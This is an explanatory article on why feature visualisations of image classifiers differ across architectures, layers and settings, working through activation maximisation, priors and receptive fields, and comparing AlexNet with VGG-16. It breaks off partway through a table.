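# Why feature visualisations differ across network architectures, layers and training sets, and what that implies for reading them

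## How a feature visualisation is made and what can make two of them differ

A feature visualisation is an image computed to activate one chosen part of a neural network as strongly as possible. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, use such images as clues to what the part detects. If the image is full of dog snouts, the natural guess is that the part responds to dog snouts. Researchers have used human volunteers to test how good such guesses are. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the technique in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* because the field lacked good ways to compare what different deep networks had learned.

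Feature visualisations change from layer to layer and from network to network. However, two networks with different architectures can produce different images even where they respond to the same things, and so can two runs of the calculation on a single network.

### Inside a convolutional image classifier

Most of the classic work concerns convolutional image classifiers. Such a classifier takes in a photograph and gives a score to each class, such as "school bus" or "gorilla", on a fixed list. Researchers train it on labelled photographs, usually from ImageNet, whose standard version has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes.

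The photograph enters as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer holds a set of filters, each a small square of weights. The network lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number underneath and adds up the products to get an activation. A filter with positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right half gives a large activation wherever a bright area has a darker one to its right. The network repeats this calculation across the image, and the resulting map of activations is called a channel. Each entry in the map is a neuron. The word "unit" covers both neurons and channels. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) studies a near-copy of AlexNet, an influential classifier from 2012. The near-copy's fifth layer has 256 channels, each a map of 13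 by 13 neurons.

Filters in the second layer slide over the first layer's channels instead of over pixels, so they can respond to combinations of edges, and later layers combine those combinations. Between these layers are simpler operations. A rectifier, or ReLU, replaces negative activations with zero. Max-pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood and usually shrinks the map. Moving a layer's filters two or more positions at a time also shrinks the map. A layer's stride is the distance in input pixels between its neighbouring positions. The final layers combine the remaining activations into one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

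A neuron in the first layer depends only on the pixels under its filter. Neurons further up depend on more of the image, because each of their inputs already sums up a patch. The region of the input image that can affect a unit is its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived its size for many designs. Where the layers form a single chain, each added layer enlarges the field by this rule:

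new size = old size + (filter width − 1) × current stride

Each layer widens the receptive field by one less than its filter width, multiplied by the stride of the layer underneath, measured in input pixels. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide and are applied every 4 pixels, so the field is 11 and the stride is 4. The pooling step that follows is three positions wide, so it adds 2 × 4 pixels and brings the field to 19. It moves two positions at a time, which doubles the stride to 8. The five-wide filters of the second convolutional layer then add 4 × 8 pixels, bringing the field to 51. A large stride in an early layer therefore enlarges the field of every layer above it.

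Pixels outside a neuron's receptive field don't affect its activation, so activation maximisation gains nothing by changing them. Inside the field, central pixels have more influence than pixels at the edge because they reach the neuron by more routes. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) found that this influence follows a bell curve and occupies only a fraction of the theoretical field. A small motif in the middle of a large field may therefore be small only because of how the network is wired.

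### Activation maximisation

The procedure that makes the images is training turned around: the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the method, write the goal as

x* = argmax a(x)

where x stands for all the pixel values of an image, a(x) for the activation of the chosen unit, and argmax for the image at which that activation is highest.

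No formula gives this image directly, so the computer climbs towards it. It starts from random noise or a blank image and works out the gradient, which gives for every pixel the rate at which the activation would rise if that pixel's value went up slightly. Then it changes all the pixels at once by a small amount:

new image = old image + step size × gradient

The procedure repeats this step hundreds or thousands of times. It ends at a local maximum, which may not be the highest one, although runs from different random starts often produce similar images.

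The quantity a(x) can be defined in several ways. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, list a neuron at one position, a whole channel, a whole layer and a class score among the options, and used channels for most of their pictures. A channel's total counts every position, so repeating a motif across the image can raise it. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) made the first such images for ImageNet classes in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They maximised the logit rather than the probability, because a probability also rises when the scores of the other classes fall. When they tried probabilities, the pictures showed little. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that probabilities were harder to optimise. They also note that an image that maximises the "hartebeest" logit is likely to excite "impala" strongly as well, because the two antelopes look alike. Such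 a picture may not show what is peculiar to the hartebeest unit.

### Why the plain method gives noise

Without any restriction, optimisation usually produces a high-frequency pattern, a fine pixel-scale texture that activates the network but means nothing to a person. Nguyen and colleagues show one such image, which an AlexNet variant classifies as a bell pepper but which looks like speckle to a human viewer. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), plain maximisation also often produced fine artefacts like those in adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations that make a network misclassify them.

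A network's weights may partly explain why gradient ascent produces fine patterns, though Yosinski and colleagues call this explanation tentative. Photographs contain more coarse structure than fine structure. Over ImageNet photographs, they report, the five coarsest edge filters in the first layer had an average activation of 90, against 5.4 for the five finest. For both to have a similar influence on a second-layer unit, the unit needs larger weights on the fine filters. A small change in a fine pattern then affects the unit more than an equal change in a coarse one, so fine changes accumulate during gradient ascent.

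The evidence on wiring is firmer. The gradient passes backwards through every layer to reach the pixels, and Simonyan and colleagues describe what each operation does to it. ReLU blocks it wherever the input was negative. Max-pooling sends it only to the position that held the largest value in each window. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) uses a small example to show how strides can also add a pattern. A two-by-two filter with three weights of 1 and one of −1 moves across a 16-by-16 image two pixels at a time. The windows do not overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight, and the gradient of the summed output is a regular grid with −1 at one pixel in four and 1 everywhere else. If the filter moved one pixel at a time, every pixel away from the border would be multiplied by all four weights in turn and receive the same gradient, 2.

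Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured this kind of effect in ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier. The share of fine detail in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step, and an untrained copy with random weights showed a similar trend. The fine detail fell when they replaced max-pooling with average-pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly over the neighbourhood. VGG-16, another classifier, gave similar results. They studied heat maps that explain single classifications, not feature visualisations, but activation maximisation uses the same kind of gradient. Since the untrained copy had learned nothing, some of the texture in feature visualisations very likely comes from the network's architecture.

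### Priors

To get a readable picture, researchers constrain the search, usually with a penalty:

x* = argmax [a(x) − R(x)]

Here R(x) is a number that grows as the image looks less like a natural image. Any constraint meant to keep the image looking natural is called a prior, or regulariser.

Simonyan and colleagues penalised large pixel values, with an R(x) equal to the sum of the squared pixel values times a constant. It is hard to do without some limit of this sort. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) explain in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* that in a network without normalisation layers (steps that rescale activations), a stronger image produces stronger activations, so the climb could go on for ever. Mahendran and Vedaldi also penalised total variation, which measures differences between neighbouring pixels. One standard version of that penalty left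 isolated spikes in their reconstructions, and the version that removed the spikes made the images blurrier.

Yosinski and colleagues got a similar smoothing by blurring the image every few steps. Olah and colleagues point out that both methods weaken genuine edges along with the noise. Random shifts avoid some of this problem. Before each step, the computer moves the image a few pixels in a random direction, and often rotates or rescales it slightly. A texture that excites the unit only when it lines up exactly with the grid of strides then gains little from one step to the next, while a shape that still excites it after a small movement keeps getting stronger.

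Any image is a sum of waves, some broad and some fine, and another approach is to adjust these waves instead of the pixels. Olah and colleagues adjusted the waves' strengths, on a scale that makes the fine ones grow more slowly. This optimisation in frequency space keeps the same local maxima but changes the direction of steepest ascent, so when there are many maxima it can reach a different one. Olah and colleagues could not settle whether the method acts as a prior or only saves time. Their ordinary runs were still improving very slowly when they stopped, but the change of scale did seem to reduce fine patterns when all other priors were off. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) briefly describes a later method, MACO, which fixes the strength of each frequency at its average in real images and adjusts only the positions of the waves.

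Learned image generators are the strongest of the computed priors. A generator is a second network trained to turn a short code into a realistic picture. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) adjusts this code, rather than the pixels, to increase a neuron's activation, so every candidate is an image the generator can produce. The results look almost like photographs, but it can be unclear whether a given detail came from the generator or from the network under study.

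Olah and colleagues place a search through real photographs at the far end of the same scale. The photographs from a collection that excite a unit most are its dataset examples. They contain no unnatural texture, and a researcher can also look at photographs that excite the unit only moderately. But they are ambiguous. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph does not show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that the customary top nine photographs may show just one of several things that excite the unit.

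Feature visualisations and dataset examples can be checked against each other. In Inception-V1, the 2014 image classifier also called GoogLeNet, Olah and colleagues' visualisation of one unit showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. They then generated several images at once, with a term that made them differ from one another. Some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur.

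These priors are still commonly used. *SALVE* (2025) combines the penalties on large pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels with random transformations. It uses them to visualise the features of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits a layer's activity into simpler components. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) uses much the same set for diffusion models, which generate images instead of classifying them.

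### The image as a product

The image that maximises a(x) − R(x) also maximises exp(a(x)) × exp(−R(x)), because the exponential turns a sum into a product and keeps the order of the values. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat exp(−R(x)) as an implicit prior probability, meaning how likely the image is before the network's response is taken into account. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016) has an earlier version for classes, which multiplies the probability of the image by the probability of the class given the image. On this view, leaving out the penalty R(x) means treating all images, including television static, as equally likely.

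So a feature visualisation always depends on both the unit's response and the kinds of images the prior favours. Zhou and colleagues also point out that the highest-scoring image can be quite unlike the images that ordinarily excite the unit, a problem that a better penalty does not remove.

A toy example shows how the mixing works. Let an image consist of only two ingredients, an amount x₁ of a coarse pattern and an amount x₂ of a fine one. The unit is linear, with weight w₁ on the coarse pattern and w₂ on the fine one, and the penalties on the two are p₁ and p₂. The task is to maximise

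w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − ½(p₁x₁² + p₂x₂²)

We can solve for each ingredient separately. The slope with respect to x₁ is w₁ − p₁x₁, which is zero at x₁ = w₁/p₁. Likewise, x₂ = w₂/p₂, so the amount of each ingredient in the image is the unit's weight for it divided by its penalty.

| Weights (coarse, fine) | Penalties (coarse, fine) | Image (coarse, fine) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 3 |
| 1, 3 | 1, 9 | 1, 0.33 |
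| 1, 27 | 1, 9 | 1, 3 |

The unit with weights (1, 3) gives a picture that is mostly fine texture when the penalties are equal, and mostly coarse when the penalty on fine patterns is heavier. Under that heavier penalty, a different unit with nine times as much weight on the fine pattern gives exactly the picture that the first unit gave under equal penalties. Anyone who knew the penalties could multiply them back in and recover the weights. This does not work for a real network, because its response is not linear and the gradient changes from image to image.

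The number of optimisation steps also affects the image. With weights (1, 3), penalties (1, 9), a blank starting image and a step size of 0.1, the image after one step is (0.1, 0.3), which has three times as much of the fine pattern as the coarse one. The coarse pattern becomes the stronger of the two only at the fourth step, and the image then approaches (1, 0.33). Someone who stopped before the fourth step would see mostly the fine pattern and describe a texture detector.

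A pattern can fill most of a unit's visualisation but contribute little to the unit's response to ordinary photographs. Suppose a typical photograph contains the coarse pattern in amount 1 and the fine pattern in amount 0.01. The unit with weights (1, 3) then has an activation of 1.03, of which the fine pattern supplies 0.03, or about 3%. Under equal penalties, the unit's visualisation would still consist mainly of the fine pattern.

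### Three sources of difference

When two feature visualisations differ, the units may have learned to respond to different content in real images. The networks may also pass gradients to the pixels differently because of their strides, pooling and receptive field sizes. Or the visualisations may have been made with different settings (the prior, random shifts, starting image, step size or number of steps). Often more than one of these explanations applies.

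An experimenter can isolate the effect of settings, design or learning by holding the other two fixed. To isolate settings, the experimenter visualises the same unit again with different ones. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of their priors and kept four that gave recognisable but dissimilar pictures. For the "gorilla" logit of a single network, one combination brought out coarse shapes, another fine patterns, and a third only a sparse set of important regions. A similar contrast between images from two networks is therefore little evidence that the networks differ, unless the settings match. To isolate design, the experimenter can use the comparison with an untrained network or swap one pooling method for another, since neither relies on a difference in training images. To isolate learning, the experimenter changes the training while keeping design and settings the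 same, and can look at dataset examples to see whether the units respond to different photographs.

Published recipes vary a good deal, so the network is seldom the only difference between how two papers made their pictures. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps at a learning rate (the base step size) of 0.05, shifting the image by up to 16 pixels, then slightly scaling and rotating it, then shifting it again by up to 8 pixels. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025), which also optimises in frequency space, uses 2,048 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 and adds noise that fades during the run.

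Using the same recipe for both networks does not fully solve this. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the prior may not be general enough and may favour one network or dataset over another. They also warn that networks of different design, especially of different depth, often need different settings to give their best images.

The evidence for the warning about priors is mixed. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* reports in its abstract that its generator transfers "well" to new datasets but only "somewhat well" to other architectures, and a bias there would do the most harm when comparing architectures. But when Nguyen and colleagues trained a network on photographs with the colour channels swapped, a generator trained on normal photographs still produced images in the swapped colours. This suggests that the network's contribution can remain visible despite a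 strong prior, at least for something as simple as colour.

Given the warning about depth, an experimenter must choose between using the same settings for every network and tuning each one separately. Shared settings may suit one network badly, making its images look worse for reasons unrelated to what it learned. Separate tuning avoids this, but then the settings differ as well as the networks. Mahendran and Vedaldi faced this problem when they tried to visualise three networks with essentially one set of parameters. The range of activations varied so much between networks that they could find no single constant to balance activation against penalty. Instead, they scaled each unit by its receptive field and by the largest activation it reached on ImageNet's validation photographs. They also set the random shifts to a quarter of the stride, so that deeper layers got larger shifts.

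## AlexNet from its first layer to its last

AlexNet is an old network, but a convenient one for following how feature visualisations change with depth, because it has only eight layers with weights and several groups visualised its units, mostly between 2014 and 2016. The first five layers, conv1 to conv5, are convolutional. The last three, fc6 to fc8, are fully connected, so every neuron in them receives all the activations of the layer below. fc8 outputs the 1,000 logits.

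### How much of the image each layer covers

A neuron's receptive field limits the size of its picture, and in AlexNet the field grows quickly with depth. Applying the rule for chains of layers to the whole network gives the sizes below, which match the list in Mahendran and Vedaldi.

| Layer | Filter or window width | Stride underneath (pixels) | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
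| pooling | 3 | 4 | 19 |
| conv2 | 5 | 8 | 51 |
| pooling | 3 | 8 | 67 |
| conv3 | 3 | 16 | 99 |
| conv4 | 3 | 16 | 131 |
| conv5 | 3 | 16 | 163 |
| pooling | 3 | 16 | 195 |
| fc6 | 6 | 32 | 355 |
| fc7, fc8 | 1 | 32 | 355 |

The input image is 227 pixels wide. The receptive field of the fully connected layers is wider because the network adds a border of zeros around its maps, and the outer part of the field falls on this border.

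A conv1 neuron covers about a twentieth of the image's width, so a wheel or face of ordinary size cannot fit in its visualisation, whatever the network has learned. A conv5 neuron covers almost three quarters of the width. Visualisations therefore grow more complex from layer to layer partly because later neurons cover more of the image. The area a neuron effectively uses is often smaller than the table suggests. When Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed a photograph of a monkey from only the central five-by-five block of activations in each convolutional layer, the region that reappeared was in some cases much smaller than the theoretical receptive field.

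### The first layer: the picture is the filter

If w is the list of a conv1 neuron's weights and x the list of pixel values in its patch, the activation is

w · x = |w| × |x| × cos θ

where |x| is the size of the image (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) and θ is the angle between the two lists when we treat them as arrows. The weights are fixed. If the size of the image is fixed too, only the angle can change, and cos θ reaches its maximum of 1 when the image points in the same direction as the weights. The best image is then the filter itself, made brighter or fainter. The neuron also adds a constant and applies a ReLU, but neither changes which image is best.

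For a filter with two weights, 3 and −4, and images of size 5, the image (5, 0) gives an activation of 15 and (0, −5) gives 20. The image (3, −4), a copy of the filter, gives 25, the highest activation for any image of that size. Penalising squared pixel values instead of fixing the image size leads to the same picture. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels would blur it somewhat.

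Conv1 doesn't need activation maximisation, because its weights can be displayed directly as small colour images. In AlexNet these are mostly striped edge filters at various angles and widths, along with blobs of colour. They leave little to interpret, since each image shows the neuron's whole calculation except the bias term. This is no longer true at conv2, where a ReLU and a pooling step come between the pixels and the filter.

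AlexNet's design also affected these early layers. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2014) examined them with a method that starts from real photographs and traces a unit's strong activation back through the network to the pixels. The conv1 filters covered very coarse and very fine patterns, with little in between. The conv2 pictures contained aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a grid samples fine detail too sparsely, which they attributed to conv1's stride of 4. They then trained a network with first-layer filters 7 pixels wide and a stride of 2. Its pictures were cleaner, and its top five guesses missed the correct class for 16.5% of validation photographs, down from 18.1%. The new network also had denser connections in conv3 to conv5, so the smaller stride may not explain all of the improvement in accuracy.

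### A colour group and an edge group

AlexNet's conv1 filters fall into two groups because of a hardware limit. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that early graphics processors had too little memory for the whole model, so each of two processors stored and computed one half. The halves exchanged no information in the first two layers. After training, one half of conv1 held black-and-white edge filters and the other held coarse colour filters. Mahendran and Vedaldi rebuilt an abstract image from each half of a near-copy of AlexNet. One reconstruction mainly recovered the colours, while the other recovered the sharp edges and brightness.

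The split sorts the filters but probably does not create the two kinds. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) reports that the same division appears in retrained copies of AlexNet, in other designs whose first layers have two branches, and in such networks trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs. The paper also examines Inception-V1, whose first two convolutional layers have no branches. It applies singular value decomposition to the absolute values of the weights between those layers to find the main patterns in which neurons connect to which. The strongest pattern separated colour filters from black-and-white ones, and the second seemed to separate fine from coarse. So even without a split, edge filters and colour filters tend to feed different neurons.

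This account led to the prediction that with more than two branches, the filters should also separate by fineness, and they did in a small network with four first-layer branches. The cause of the sorting is less certain. Voss and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in training, in which a branch that happens to start with some colour filters develops second-layer units that use colour, and those units in turn make the branch more likely to develop further colour filters.

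In *Acquisition of similar properties by filters in the same stream*, Tamura (2025) trained 16 copies of an AlexNet variant with 32 separate first-layer streams of two filters each. The streams merge in pairs, layer by layer, until two remain at conv5. In the copy that Tamura illustrates, the 16 streams on one side of the final merger held many orientation-selective filters, and the 16 on the other side held colour-selective ones. Across all 16 copies, the difference between two filters' selectivity for orientation or colour depended on how many layers up their streams first merged.

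Features are only faintly sorted by branch in AlexNet's later layers. Voss and colleagues saw dozens of small clusters there instead of one overall division, and could not rule out that they were finding patterns in noise. The sorting is clearer in InceptionV1's later layers. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) found colour features concentrated in one branch of a later block, while features for animal parts tended to be in another. A sheet of visualisations can therefore look sorted in a branched network and jumbled in an unbranched one even if both networks contain the same features.

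### Middle layers: patterns that are hard to name

From conv3 onwards the pictures become intricate, and descriptions of them start to conflict. Mahendran and Vedaldi showed the first few channels of each layer rather than hand-picking examples. Their printed examples come from VGG-M, a close relative of AlexNet with more filters and smaller strides, and they describe AlexNet's results as "entirely analogous if a little blurrier". Some pictures suggested an object or part of one, but most had no obvious meaning. Mahendran and Vedaldi suspected that meaning may lie in combinations of units, in which case a picture of one unit would show only part of it.

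Yosinski and colleagues make nearly the same network look more legible. Their overview shows wheels, eyes, shoulders, faces and bottles. They say they chose these images by hand to show diversity and interpretability, though they also published a picture for every channel of the five convolutional layers. The two groups also used different priors. Neither group counted what share of channels a viewer could name, so the legible examples show that such channels exist but not how common they are.

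Yosinski and colleagues also tested some readings by moving themselves and objects in front of a webcam while watching the activations. Channel 151 of conv5 responded to faces across changes in size, pose and lighting, although ImageNet has no class for faces. The nine photographs that activated it most all showed human faces, but it also responded to a cat and to lions. Another conv5 channel responded most strongly to dog faces and also to flowers on a blanket. Its feature visualisations partly showed flowers, but its top nine photographs contained none, so someone relying on these usual dataset examples would have missed the response to flowers.

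The progression also appears without activation maximisation. Zeiler and Fergus used their projections from photographs to examine a random selection of channels in their modified AlexNet. They found corners and edge-colour combinations in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole keyboards and dogs in the fifth. The photographs that most strongly activated one fifth-layer channel seemed to have little in common, but the projections highlighted the grass in the background.

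This method has its own bias, because it reuses the positions of the pooling maxima from the photograph, which makes the result resemble the photograph. Patches for deeper units are also larger and hold more complete objects. But Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over some photographs, and the activity of the strongest fifth-layer channel dropped sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the projection. The objects are therefore unlikely to appear only because the patches are large.

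### The final layer: scrambled parts

Images made to maximise a logit are easier to recognise. Mahendran and Vedaldi maximised the logits for classes such as "goose", "black swan" and "tree frog", and could identify several parts of the animal, or even several animals, in every image. The parts were fragmented and out of place, and did not form a single coherent body.

Mahendran and Vedaldi take this as a sign that the final layers are highly invariant to pose and occlusion. Their reconstructions of photographs support this interpretation. Images rebuilt from the fully connected layers contain parts like those of the originals, but arranged differently. When the reconstructions used a suitable prior, AlexNet still gave more than 80% of them the same class as the original photograph in most tests, so it evidently does not need a correct layout to classify an image correctly.

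The logits probably carry some information about overall shape. With only simple priors, Yosinski and colleagues produced images of beetles with coherent structure across more than 100 pixels. A search that rewarded only isolated patches of beetle texture would be unlikely to line up parts that far apart.

The procedure also contributes to the scrambling. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, point out that each step of activation maximisation both strengthens the ostrich already in the image and starts new fragments of ostrich elsewhere, and that the gradient does not separate the two. Each pixel changes according to its own gradient, and nothing in the step ties a head to a body. If one ostrich head raises the logit by 10 and a second raises it by another 6, the highest-scoring image will contain many heads, although one is enough to recognise the bird.

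Nguyen and colleagues reduced the repetition by changing only the optimisation settings. They began with heavy smoothing, which tends to produce one blurred object in the middle. Over three phases of 150 steps each, they weakened the smoothing and enlarged the canvas, while keeping the region they optimised close to the centre. They then used thirty steps to sharpen the centre alone and ten to even out the rest. The resulting images had far fewer duplicated fragments. Since the network's weights had not changed, much of the repetition must come from how the image was computed.

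The new settings tend to produce a single central object, as in a typical ImageNet photograph, so a tidy picture of one milk can is weak evidence that the logit responds more strongly to that arrangement. The scrambled picture suggests only that these parts raise the score in many positions. To test how much the arrangement matters, one could cut up real photographs, rearrange the pieces and measure how far the logit falls.

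### Units with several preferred stimuli

The "grocery store" logit has to be high both for rows of fruit and for a shopfront seen from the car park. A single run of activation maximisation may mix the two or show just one. Multifaceted feature visualisation, the main method in the paper by Nguyen and colleagues, gives each kind of stimulus, or facet, its own starting image:

1. Collect the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class and record the 4,096 activations that each one produces in fc7.
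2. Compress each list to 50 numbers and then to two, so that every photograph becomes a point on a plane and photographs with similar activations lie close together.
3. Divide the points into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster.
5. Run activation maximisation from each of the ten blurry averages instead of from noise.

For a unit below the final layer, the procedure starts from the 1,000 validation photographs, or patches of them, that excite the unit most.

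The results for "bell pepper" include a single red pepper, a group of yellow ones and green ones on the plant. Those for "movie theater" show either rows of seats indoors or the façade by day or night. Some grocery-store images are so full of produce that the network gives a higher score to "custard apple" or "fig" than to "grocery store".

Deeper units have more distinct facets. Units in conv1 and conv2 had no noticeable ones. From conv3 upwards, pictures of the same unit differed first in rotation and colour, then, in higher layers, in the number of objects, and finally in the type of object. A conv1 unit receives input from a patch only 11 pixels wide, which has no room for different numbers of objects, so the network's wiring also accounts for part of this trend.

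The fully connected layers below the logits behave differently. Visualising one fc6 neuron produced what looks like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver from almost any starting image. The photographs that activated it included sharks and whales, but also bells, human faces and trucks. It may respond to underwater scenes, or to a round outline like that of diving goggles. Nguyen and colleagues tried two methods for locating the responsible pixels, but neither determined what the neuron responds to.

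Each run starts from an average of photographs, so some of the variety might come directly from the starting image. Several cases suggest that the network contributes too. Runs that began from photographs of stuffed peppers ended in whole peppers, and runs for "ostrich" that began from an average of mostly wild dogs, cows and giraffes ended in ostriches. Starting images halfway between two facets usually led to one or the other, not to a blend. The number of facets isn't evidence about the network, because the experimenters chose to use ten clusters. The method does establish that agreement between runs from random noise, which Erhan and colleagues had observed, does not show that a unit has only one preferred stimulus.

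### Settings that change with depth

Part of the contrast between layers may come from settings. The clearest evidence is from inversion, in which the computer rebuilds a photograph from the activations it produced in one layer. It starts from noise and looks for

x* = argmin [R(x) + C × d(x)]

Here d(x) measures how far the image's activations are from the photograph's, and R(x) is again the prior. A larger C gives more weight to matching the activations and less to the prior.

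For AlexNet, Mahendran and Vedaldi used C = 300 up to conv3, 100 for conv4, 20 for conv5 and 1 for everything after. They had found that a strong prior made reconstructions from early layers much less accurate but had little or no effect on accuracy in deep layers. Early layers retain nearly all the detail of a photograph, which a strong prior smooths away. Deep layers have discarded much of that detail, so the prior has to supply it.

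They also asked 13 people unfamiliar with this line of research which reconstructions were easier to understand. The images came from 25 photographs and four depths (the first pooling step, conv3, the last pooling step and fc8), with no prior, a weak one (C = 100) or a strong one (C = 1). Each person saw pairs that differed only in the strength of the prior. Some prior was better than none at every depth, and for very deep layers people favoured the strong one. The study is small, but it shows that changing the strength of the prior visibly changes the picture at the same layer. In a series of reconstructions where C drops from 300 to 1, the increasing looseness of the images therefore cannot be attributed to the network alone.

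Their feature visualisations avoid this problem because they kept C at 1 for every layer. But their random shifts scale with the stride, so the largest shift in AlexNet is zero pixels for conv1, one for conv2, three for conv3 to conv5 and seven for the fully connected layers. In a test on AlexNet's "tree frog" logit, they found that random shifts produced larger and crisper structures. The larger shifts may therefore account for some of the large structures in the final layers.

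Yosinski and colleagues made their whole overview, from conv1 to fc8, with one combination of priors. The images still went from edges to object parts, and the variation between runs rose markedly from conv5 to fc6. So the order of the progression does not depend on adjusting the settings from layer to layer, though how sharply the images appear to change between layers may well depend on it.

### The same progression in later networks

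Recent work finds much the same order in newer convolutional networks. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, visualised MobileNet, a small classifier, and ResNet50V2, a much larger one, using 1,000 optimisation steps for every image. MobileNet's early layers produced edges and fine stripes, its middle layers honeycombs, grids and spirals, and its later layers fur, eyes and flower-like shapes. ResNet50V2's images came closer to coherent object parts. Objects can still repeat within an image, as when MobileNet's "ladybug" logit produced a cluster of ladybugs. The researchers relied on their own descriptions of the pictures and did not measure complexity or use a panel of viewers. They also tested a vision transformer, which produced complex patterns spanning the image by the fifth layer.

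A given stage can appear at different layers in different networks, and even in different versions of one design. VGG-16 spreads a similar build-up over more layers than AlexNet. *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (2026) placed ready-made edge filters in front of ResNet18, an 18-layer classifier, then trained a simple linear classifier on each block's output to see how well it separated the classes. With the edge filters, accuracy peaked at an earlier block, especially when the filters came in several sizes, although the full network did about equally well either way. The test used images taken at a single distance and measured class information, not visualisations. Still, it suggests that a network given ready-made edges needs fewer layers to reach the same point, so matching layer numbers are a poor basis for comparing pictures from two networks.

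## AlexNet and VGG-16 compared: same training images, different design

AlexNet, VGG-M and VGG-16 all learned to sort the same ImageNet photographs into the same 1,000 classes. Mahendran and Vedaldi visualised all three with one procedure, so they could compare the designs while the training images stayed the same. The visualisations differ in complexity, detail, colour and object size. Mahendran and Vedaldi suggest causes for most of these differences but did not retrain any network to test them.

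### Three designs

VGG-16 is named after Oxford's Visual Geometry Group and the network's 16 layers with weights. Its convolutional filters are all 3 positions wide and move one position at a time, whereas AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide and move 4 pixels at a time. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, compared with AlexNet's five. Max-pooling steps divide the 13 into five groups, so "conv4_3" is the third convolutional layer of the fourth group. Unlike VGG-16, AlexNet also has normalisation layers, which scale down strong activations, after conv1 and conv2.

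VGG-M's design lies between those of AlexNet and VGG-16. In *Return of the Devil in the Details*, Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014) based it on Zeiler and Fergus's redesign of AlexNet, with first-layer filters 7 pixels wide and a stride of 2. It keeps AlexNet's five convolutional layers and two normalisation layers, but has 512 filters in each of the last three convolutional layers, where AlexNet has 384, 384 and 256. VGG-M is therefore a partial control, because differences between its images and AlexNet's cannot be due to the number of layers or the presence of normalisation.

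The receptive fields, in pixels, grow at different rates:

| Layer or group | AlexNet | VGG-M | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 | 7 | 3, 5 |
| conv2 | 51 | 27 | 10, 14 |
| conv3 | 99 | 75 | 24, 32, 40 |
| conv4 | 131 | 107 | 60, 76, 92 |
| conv5 | 163 | 139 | 132, 164, 196 |
| fc6 to fc8 | 355 | 331 | 404 |

In VGG-16, the cumulative stride starts at 1 and doubles at every pooling step, so each convolutional layer in the first group adds 2 pixels to the width of the receptive field, and each one in the fifth adds 32. VGG-16's fourth convolutional layer, conv2_2, is its first to have a larger receptive field than AlexNet's conv1.

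### Complexity builds up more gradually in VGG-16

VGG-16 takes more layers than AlexNet or VGG-M to get from edges to intricate patterns. Mahendran and Vedaldi judged by eye that images from conv5 in AlexNet and VGG-M are about as complex as those from conv4_3 and conv5_1 in VGG-16. Images from VGG-16's conv5_2 and conv5_3 looked considerably more complex.

The wider receptive field of VGG-16's conv5_3, 196 pixels against 163 in AlexNet's conv5, does not alone explain why its images are more complex. VGG-16's conv5_2 covers 164 pixels, almost the same as AlexNet's conv5, and its images are still more complex. Images from VGG-16's conv4_3 match those from AlexNet's conv5 in complexity, with a field of only 92 pixels.

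Conv5_2 also does not seem to use a larger part of its receptive field than AlexNet's conv5 does. Luo and colleagues found that the influence of a neuron's inputs follows a bell curve across its field. If all the weights in a layer were equal and pooling took averages, each layer would add stride² × (width² − 1)/12 to the variance of that curve. The total over all layers gives a standard deviation of about 27 pixels for AlexNet's conv5 and 23 for VGG-16's conv5_2. Real weights are not equal, but the architecture gives no reason to expect conv5_2 to draw on a wider area.

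The number of layers is a more likely reason for VGG-16's more complex images than the number of filters. By conv5_2 the signal has passed through 12 convolutions, each followed by a ReLU, compared with five in AlexNet, so the network has more steps in which to combine simple patterns into complicated ones. VGG-M has as many filters in conv5 as VGG-16 does, but its images are only about as complex as AlexNet's.

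Reconstructions of photographs suggest a slightly different correspondence. When Mahendran and Vedaldi rebuilt a photograph of a red fox from the activations in each layer, the results from conv5_1, conv5_2 and conv5_3 all resembled those from conv5 in the two shallower networks. Which layer of VGG-16 is closest to AlexNet's conv5 therefore depends on what one compares:

| Basis of the match | Closest layers in VGG-16 |
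|---|---|
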